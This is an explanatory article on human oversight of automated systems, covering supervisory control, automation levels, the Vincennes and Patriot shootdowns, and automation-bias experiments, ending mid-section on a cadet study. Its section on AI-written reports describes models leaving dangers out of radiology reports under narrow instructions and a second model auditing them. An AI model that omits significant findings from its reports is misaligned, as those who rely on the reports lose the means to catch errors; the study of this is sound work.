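# Human control and judgement in human-in-the-loop automated systems

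## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task itself and leaves some decision or intervention to a person, the operator. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road, a program that rates X-rays for a doctor, and an air-defence battery that picks out incoming missiles and waits for an officer's approval. Laws and safety rules often require an operator as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes, but this works only if the operator's judgement can still change what happens. That is in doubt whenever the machine supplies both the facts and an evaluation of them.

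A decision aid is software that classifies a case or recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 experiment published in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with software that suggested a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

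A radiologist reading a mammogram with software sees the image and the software's suggested category, then decides which category to report. In a clinic, that choice affects whether the woman goes home or comes back for more tests, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software can change the outcome. The radiologist does not control other factors, such as the data behind the software or how many scans are waiting. In one experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence, which in this case was the mammogram itself.

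### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the operator's role in such systems supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traces the term to the way a manager works with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff.

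In the strict sense of the term, the computer runs a control loop on its own. It reads its sensors, acts on the process and reads the sensors again, with at most a blanket authorisation from the operator. In the broader sense, the computer may only condense data into displays or expand the operator's commands into detailed steps. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything the operator sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

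They describe the operator's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when the automatic control has to stop, and learning from the result for the next plan. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the closing door. In a complex plant, the operator cannot be aware of every event at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information.

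What the machine does when the operator does nothing also matters. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, so it waits if the operator is distracted or unsure. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead in that case, because it acts unless a person stops it. The lift door is an on-the-loop system, since it closes by default.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", which covers both. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the laws they survey regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do the job.

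### Four functions that a machine can take over

Both labels describe the moment just before the machine acts. By then other parts of the task are already complete, and a machine may have done them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

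- Acquiring information: sensing and registering data, as a radar does when it scans the sky.
- Analysing information: combining the data and drawing inferences, such as where an aircraft is heading.
- Choosing an action: selecting among the alternatives, for example which of several aircraft to intercept.
- Carrying out the action: steering, firing, or sending the letter.

The scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help, and at the highest, it decides everything and ignores the human. At level five, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. Human in the loop (level five) and human on the loop (level six) are therefore adjacent on this scale. An operator's position on the scale does not indicate who gathered and analysed the information.

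An operator can keep control of the final action after the machine has taken over the two functions before it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulated mission. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. In the lift, by contrast, the machine carries out the action, but the operator sees the passenger directly and needs no computer to know what a closing door will do.

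The pilot has much more power than the radiologist but a much weaker basis for using it. If the computer has misidentified the target, the pilot cannot detect the mistake without an independent view of the target, which the release button does not provide. The radiologist is better placed to catch an error because the image the software evaluated is still available to examine.

Designers still have good reasons to automate the first two functions. The pilots in the simulation also had to keep the aircraft on track by hand, and did so less accurately when they had no help with targeting. For operators who command several uncrewed vehicles, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, and treated automating decisions as a separate question. One person can hardly watch every camera on every vehicle. But the operator then has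 to decide using information that the machine has already selected and labelled.

### The formal right to decide and real authority

The radiologist and the pilot both have the formal right to decide, but real authority is the ability to change the outcome for good reasons. An operator lacks it if they override the system at random, or if they see an error but nobody acts on their objection. Writers on law and ethics discuss the demand for substantive control under the term "meaningful human control", which authors and states define in different ways.

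The EDPS gives two examples of the gap. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Durham, police officers used a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

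The Ofqual case is clear, but the Durham case is less so, because officers who agree with a tool for their own reasons leave the same record as officers who defer to it. Telling them apart requires either cases in which the tool was wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, or an estimate of the operators' causal share, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person rather than the machine.

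Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an operator needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person can serve that purpose only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power. The operator can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores the operator's actions by default; the paper calls these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.
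- Epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the situation. The operator understands what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control. The operator can decide on any of the available courses and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep takes this away, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
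- Fitting intentions. The operator wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions in full.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an operator who also has fitting intentions is effective. The first three conditions also come close to defining real authority, while intentions determine how the operator uses it.

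The conditions rely on vague words like "enough" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. A designer can therefore use the conditions to find out what an arrangement lacks, but not to determine whether it is effective enough.

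Sterz and colleagues do not list time separately, but treat time pressure as something that reduces a person's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their causal power. Crootof and colleagues explicitly include time, saying that a person may legitimately bear responsibility for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it.

People overseeing an AI system can quickly run short of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, including any glance at the sample solution. Although the participants knew the subject, many found that trying to check every answer was ineffective and frustrating. The workshops examined what people checking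 AI need from an interface, so they give no figure for missed errors.

An easy case is a worker beside an assembly robot who has a stop button and sees the arm swinging towards a colleague. The button halts the robot, and the worker can see the danger directly and needs no explanation of what the button does. The worker is also alert and wants to prevent the injury. There may be only a fraction of a second to act, but that is enough because there is almost nothing to work out. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive slam on the button as a self-controlled decision, though they concede that one could call it a mere jolt.

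The same conscientious worker might instead oversee a fleet of self-driving vehicles from a control room. After weeks without incident, a warning appears, and the operator has a few seconds to override one vehicle. The override works, so the operator nominally has causal power, but the time to use it may run out before they can act. They must first find out what the vehicle is doing and whether stopping it would make things better or worse. Their attention has also drifted, as most people's would. Only the operator's intentions are intact, and sterner instructions to pay attention would do little to fix the other problems. An earlier warning or a job with more to do might help.

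### Reasons for keeping a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may play. The most familiar is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of review. The 44% error rate also suggests that review was an unreliable safeguard.

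People also stay in the loop to handle cases the designers did not foresee. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. A pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot serves the same purpose in a more urgent situation.

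Another reason to keep a human in the loop is that somebody should answer for the decision. Holding the operator responsible is fair if they had the means to decide well. Otherwise they merely take the blame, which may suit the organisation or the developer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such scapegoating because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways the operator cannot control.

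Respect for those affected is harder to define. In the strong version of the argument, letting a machine make a serious decision about someone, such as a prison sentence, treats that person as an object, and the person is owed a human decision-maker regardless of what that human makes possible. In the weaker version, the human matters for practical reasons, such as letting the person give their own account or contest the result. Crootof and colleagues find the weaker version more acceptable. Their list also includes more mundane roles, such as slowing a system down, protecting jobs and showing the public that something has been done.

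Different reasons for keeping a human in the loop call for different designs. An operator who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain the decision to the person affected needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. One who is there only to take the blame needs only to be present. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. The paper concludes that designers should ensure operators have both knowledge and a real choice when oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, and that both may matter less when the only aim is better performance.

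Two aims of human oversight, catching ordinary errors and handling unforeseen cases, sometimes conflict. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. A person chooses if the set holds several answers, and the machine proceeds alone if it holds only one. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions than people with a free choice, so the method helps catch ordinary errors. But in an unforeseen case the right answer may lie outside the set, and the operator would be unable to select it.

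## How sensors and displays shape what the operator can know

An operator who cannot see the situation directly relies on an operating picture, which is what the displays show after the system has collected, filtered, merged and labelled sensor data. Each step can lose information or introduce an error, and the operator cannot always tell when this has happened.

### From the world to the screen

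An air-defence radar measures an aircraft's distance, direction and speed, but does not detect who is on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, quotes the maker of the Crotale missile system as saying that radar shows the crew that something is flying but not what it is, while the system's infrared camera lets them tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. A crew can learn a sensor's general limits in training, but they cannot tell from the screen what it missed on a particular day.

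Software then filters out weak or slow echoes that probably come from waves or birds, since they would otherwise make the screen unreadable. If it also filters out the echo from a small drone, that part of the screen looks the same as empty sky, so the operator has no way to notice.

Next, the software joins successive echoes into a track and attaches data from other sources. One source is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft equipped to reply answers automatically with a code. Attaching the code to the track adds the assumption that the echo and the code come from the same object. If they do not, the track gives one aircraft the identity of another. The operator can catch this error only if the display shows the sources separately or the combined data look odd.

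Labelling replaces the measurements with a category such as "hostile" or "missile". The operator sees only the label, so a track that barely met the criteria for it looks the same as one that met them easily.

Many systems also rank the tracks by urgency. Ranking doesn't remove any tracks, so an operator with enough time can read the whole list. But an operator with 40 tracks and one minute may never look at the track ranked 30th.

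At the last step, the display, designers decide which values appear on the main screen, which take a keystroke to call up and which stay in the computer. Operators usually know when a value such as altitude is missing from the main screen and where to find it, but they need a reason and enough time to look.

### A limit that skill cannot overcome

Information theory sets a ceiling on what an operator can achieve with an operating picture. Let W be the state of the world, D what the display shows and X the operator's decision. The mutual information between W and D, written I(W;D), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If the world can influence the decision only through the display, then

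I(W;X) ≤ I(W;D).

The decision cannot reflect more about the world than the display did. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and its proof is short. One can split the information that D and X together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;X|D) = I(W;X) + I(W;D|X).

I(W;X|D) is the information the decision gives about the world to someone who already knows what the display showed. It is zero because the operator had no other information about the world. The last term, I(W;D|X), cannot be negative, so I(W;X) cannot exceed I(W;D). The proof makes no assumption about the operator's ability, so training, experience and more time to think do not raise this limit.

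Suppose a system labels 100 buildings "military" and ten of them are civilian. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell which ten, because the label is the same for all 100. The operator can approve every strike, which hits all ten civilian buildings, or refuse every strike. Refusing ten at random would spare, on average, one civilian building and nine military ones.

Suppose the operator also has recent photographs, which reveal civilian use at eight of the ten civilian buildings but wrongly suggest it at nine of the 90 military ones. If the operator refuses those 17 strikes and approves the other 83, two of the approved strikes hit civilian buildings, so the error rate among approved strikes falls from 10% to about 2.4%. The photographs provide about 0.16 of the 0.47 bits of information needed to sort the group perfectly. They help only because they do not share the label's mistakes.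 A map based on the same outdated records would probably repeat those mistakes.

Operators can also draw on their own knowledge. A crew member who remembers the airline timetable has information that didn't come from the screen, so the display and the timetable together limit what that person can know. Operators may still know less than this limit allows, because people can fail to use information that the system has and could show them.

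### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Rogers had fired believing that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, held different data. Its tapes, analysed for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), show a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a single transponder code, of the type that civilian aircraft use, throughout the flight.

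The mistaken identity arose because a crew member, not the Aegis system, wrongly linked a military code to the airliner. The crew member, who was responsible for identification, selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his IFF equipment accepted replies stayed near the runway because he had to move it by hand. He then saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

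Those large screens were the captain's main view of the battle. They showed positions, courses and labels but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on smaller readouts at the consoles, which Rogers did not normally use because he thought his operators read them better. A large screen also showed the airway, a corridor 20 miles wide, as a single line, so he could not see from it that the airliner, between three and four miles from the centre, was well inside the corridor. Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the middle, so he counted the distance as suspicious.

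The captain therefore depended on what people told him. The altitudes they reported were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began to report a descent, although his own readout would have shown a climb. The investigators suggest that he confused altitude with range, which was falling, or that he called out ranges and others took them for altitudes. Medical officers who advised the inquiry thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him.

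Bode and Watts offer another explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number had been reassigned to a US Navy aircraft, so anyone who called up the old number would have seen the wrong plane. The official inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but its timeline shows one operator selecting 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. Their explanation is therefore possible, but the timeline does not show that the number change led to the reports that reached the captain.

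The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it would have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. He still wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

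The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and her captain judged it to be no threat. His judgement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the airliner was heading towards the *Vincennes* and would only pass the *Sides*, which made his decision easier.

Rogers never saw the correct altitude, the one measurement that contradicted his crew, so he does not fit some analysts' description of the *Vincennes* as a case of too little trust in a machine. He had the power to hold fire and had already used it by waiting when his adviser asked to shoot at 20 miles. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone.

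### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down Tornado ZG710, a British jet returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both men on board. Relying on the battery's computer would not have saved them, because the computer was wrong. It had shown the battery's operators a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them.

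In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry traced the symbol to the system's classification criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board wanted much tighter criteria, but Bode and Watts point out that a system with narrow criteria can miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle.

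The crew also queried the aircraft by IFF before they fired, but got no reply because the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The lack of a reply was also one of the characteristics the Patriot system used to recognise hostile missiles. The same fault therefore helped produce the label and then appeared to confirm it, so the check was not independent, unlike the photographs of the buildings.

The crew lacked several better sources of information. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wide view of the airspace. The board thought such a view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path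 changed.

The Tornado crew also did not know that their IFF was not working, so they could not follow the procedure for flying without it. They had checked their IFF switches at the right times, but some power failures in the equipment may have triggered no warning in the cockpit.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the battery's crew had followed procedures. The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, but treated the fault as one cause among several. Its broader account is more useful to designers of such systems, because transponders will fail again and the criteria determine what happens when they do.

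On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both shootdowns and found that Patriot's displays, software and operating routines were poorly suited to the war. The routines were largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

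With those numbers, a system that mistook just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would report about as many false missiles as real ones, and a crew who believed every "missile" label would be wrong about half the time. The crew would need to know this to judge how far to trust the label. Bode and Watts report that the army knew before the war that the classification was not fully reliable, but treated this as a software problem it would soon fix and did not make the weakness clear to operators.

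The Tornado case suggests that human approval adds little protection when the label is wrong and the same fault affects every available check. It is poor evidence of automation bias, because the crew consulted the other source they had.

### Operating at a distance

Remote operators can lose information even when every label is correct. Someone flying a drone sees the ground through a camera and cannot feel the aircraft shake or hear the engine change. A camera with a 30-degree field of view covers a twelfth of the horizon. The pilot can turn the camera, but then loses sight of what it was showing before. The edge of the picture is obvious, though, so the pilot knows there is more to see.

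Delay can make even a complete picture out of date. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres in a fifth of a second. If video takes that long to reach a remote driver, the driver sees the car about 2.8 metres behind its true position. The command to brake also takes time to reach the car, so the remote driver may stop later than someone in the car who reacts equally fast.

Short delays also impair simple movements. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware asked people to move a cursor onto a target. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer than with almost no lag, and the error rate was 214% higher. The task is much simpler than driving, so these figures cannot be used to predict how often a remote driver would crash.

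Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the Latency Effects on Surgical Performance*, had 16 medical students perform exercises on a robotic surgery simulator with delays of up to one second, without telling them which delay they had. Completion times rose slowly at first and then steeply as the delay increased. The researchers considered delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal for remote surgery and found delays of 600 to 700 milliseconds difficult to manage. Experienced surgeons might cope better than students, though real operations also involve bleeding and moving tissue.

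A surgeon who works through a robot may lose the sense of touch. In *The Role of Force Feedback in Surgery* (2002), Wagner, Stylopoulos and Howe asked participants, from novices to senior surgeons, to expose an artery in an artificial model with a remotely controlled robot. Without force feedback, participants pressed at least 50% harder on average, their peak force at least doubled, and they made more than three times as many errors that damaged tissue. They could see the artery on video in both conditions, but the image was a poor guide to how hard they were pressing. Force feedback did not make them significantly faster or more precise, so a test of only speed and precision would not have shown the extra force and errors.

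### Reports written by AI models

For a growing number of operators, the display is a written report from an AI model. The model filters, labels and ranks information in one step, and its instructions can determine what it leaves out.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested four AI models on 64 invented radiology cases in text form. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as air trapped around a lung and compressing it. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases, respectively. None of them mentioned it in any case when told to report only the nodule.

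Shin accepts the objection that the models were only following their instructions, but answers that human observers miss things for the same reason. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. The explanation makes little difference to the person who reads the report, because the finding is missing either way.

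Newer and larger models were not consistently better at mentioning the danger. GPT-5 left it out of every usable response to a narrow request, although there were only nine pairs of responses for the ordinary nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even when instructed to report only the nodule. An operator therefore cannot assume that a capable model will mention a danger, and would need to know how the particular model behaves.

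Suppose that half of all scans contain a danger, and that a model given a narrow task mentions the danger in 8% of those scans and never reports one that is not there. A report without a warning then lowers the probability of a danger only from 50% to 48%. If the model had received the open request instead, a missing warning would have been strong evidence that the patient was safe. The reader may not be able to tell from the text which request the model received. The quality of the report does not help either, because the two models that omitted the most still completed the nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases.

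These rates come from synthetic cases, and AI models judged the answers, so the rates may not hold in a hospital. Shin also added a star or a disc to chest images and asked models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. This supports the main finding, though the result involves a star rather than a disease.

Even an experienced doctor who receives only the model's report, not the scan, cannot find what the model left out without other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms. In Shin's remedy, a second model checked the first model's report for omissions against the full case description. It found every missing danger in 24 cases. In another 24 cases without a hidden danger, it raised three false alerts, a rate that would produce many false alerts in a clinic that reads hundreds of scans a day.

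## How people weigh a machine's advice

Many systems display information and also offer the operator a conclusion, such as that a track is hostile or a lump looks malignant. The operator then has to decide how much weight to give that conclusion alongside everything else they know. People sometimes follow a machine despite good evidence that it is wrong, and sometimes ignore one that is right. Both mistakes are hard for an observer to recognise, because an operator who nearly always follows an accurate machine may be right to do so.

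### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how a person or a machine sorts cases into two kinds using uncertain evidence. For example, a machine that looks for targets in images gives every object a score. Targets score higher on average than other objects, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the machine flags an object. A flag on a target is a hit, a flag on anything else is a false alarm, and an unflagged target is a miss.

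Say the machine flags 90% of targets and 10% of other objects. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.56,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. The designers could lower the threshold until the machine catches 97.5% of targets, but it would then also flag about 27% of the other objects. A better sensor or program can raise d′, while a different threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms.

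What a flag is worth also depends on how common targets are. If 200 of 1,000 objects are targets, the machine sorts them as follows:

| | Targets | Other objects | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 3% |

A flag therefore raises the probability of a target from 20% to about 69%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3%.

Whether a 69% chance of a target is enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. To minimize expected harm, the operator should act when the odds of a target exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the operator should act when the chance of a target is above 50%. An operator with no other evidence should then act on every flag and on nothing else. This produces 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, fewer than any other policy available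 to them, so complete agreement with the machine doesn't prove bias.

The best policy changes if the operator has evidence of their own. Suppose they can recognise 80% of targets without help, mistake 20% of other objects for targets, and make errors unrelated to the machine's. They would make 200 mistakes on their own, so they should not ignore the machine. But they should not act when it flags an object that looks harmless to them. The odds of a target start at 1 to 4. The flag multiplies them by 9 (90% divided by 10%), and the operator's own impression multiplies them by a quarter (20% divided by 80%), so the probability that the object is a target is 36%. An operator who acts only when both judgements point to a target makes 72 mistakes, fewer than the machine alone. An operator who is less accurate than the machine can therefore still improve the result, as long as their errors are unrelated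 to the machine's.

### When reliance becomes bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they act on wrong machine advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people give a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people do not look at contrary evidence that they could easily consult. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

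A wrong decision after wrong advice does not by itself prove bias. The operator who had only the flags acted on 80 false ones, and each time that was the right choice given what they knew. To demonstrate bias, researchers can give participants easy access to evidence they know is better than the machine's and see whether they use it. They can also have people judge the same cases with and without the machine, then compare the mistakes it causes with those it prevents.

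The terms of signal detection also apply to the operator's reliance on advice. Following correct advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The operator's threshold is how readily they follow advice in general, and their sensitivity is how well they tell good advice from bad. Telling operators to be more sceptical may only move the threshold, so that they make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice. Operators need some sensitivity to have real authority, because without it they override the machine at random.

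### The first experiment with an unaided group

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

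The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 65% of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

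Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses and those without it averaged 83.7. Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed. A student who was busy with the joystick and left the gauges to the aid missed a few events but responded correctly to more overall. Some omission errors may therefore come from a reasonable division of attention. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the recommendation identified a particular event and a glance at the instruments would have shown that it was wrong.

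Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. False memory may partly explain this contradiction. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who described their decisions tended to remember expected cues that had not been there.

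### Doctors with and without an AI's opinion

For several years the best-known figures from medicine came from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The software's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated incorrectly.

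| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

The effect is very large, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. The researchers produced the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. The radiologists also didn't rate the same mammograms without suggestions, so some of the errors may reflect difficult images. Radiologists in a study from Milan resisted better, following deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

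In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases in the second round, so readers may have searched the images less thoroughly.

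These omission errors may have had a reasonable cause. In a screening clinic nearly all women are healthy, so when an AI marks nothing, it is nearly always right. In this test, 14 of the 20 cases the AI had classed as free of cancer were cancers, so readers who kept their expectations from the clinic would have been badly misled. The result shows how strongly the absence of AI marks can influence experienced readers, though they could miss far fewer cancers in a real clinic.

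Pathologists made fewer errors of this kind. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task, but this time they could see an AI's estimate. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half the images with a ten-second countdown.

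One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work properly, so the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong first judgement. Switches across the threshold were therefore wrong slightly more often than right, but the AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

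The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. But an expert who estimates the same image twice may cross the 25% line by chance, and how often this happens is unknown because no group made both estimates without the AI.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in each condition. It did make them worse: the average error in these cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With so few cases, the size of that difference is uncertain, but a measure based on nearly all the assessments points the same way. Researchers who study advice often calculate its weight as

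w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

A weight of about one half is reasonable for advice that is independent and roughly as good as one's own judgement, so the experts' average reliance was not excessive. They gave poor estimates less weight than good ones, but still moved towards the poor ones.

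### Cadets and annotators

Military officers may have only seconds to judge a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then learned what an AI or a human analyst had concluded, and could change their answer.

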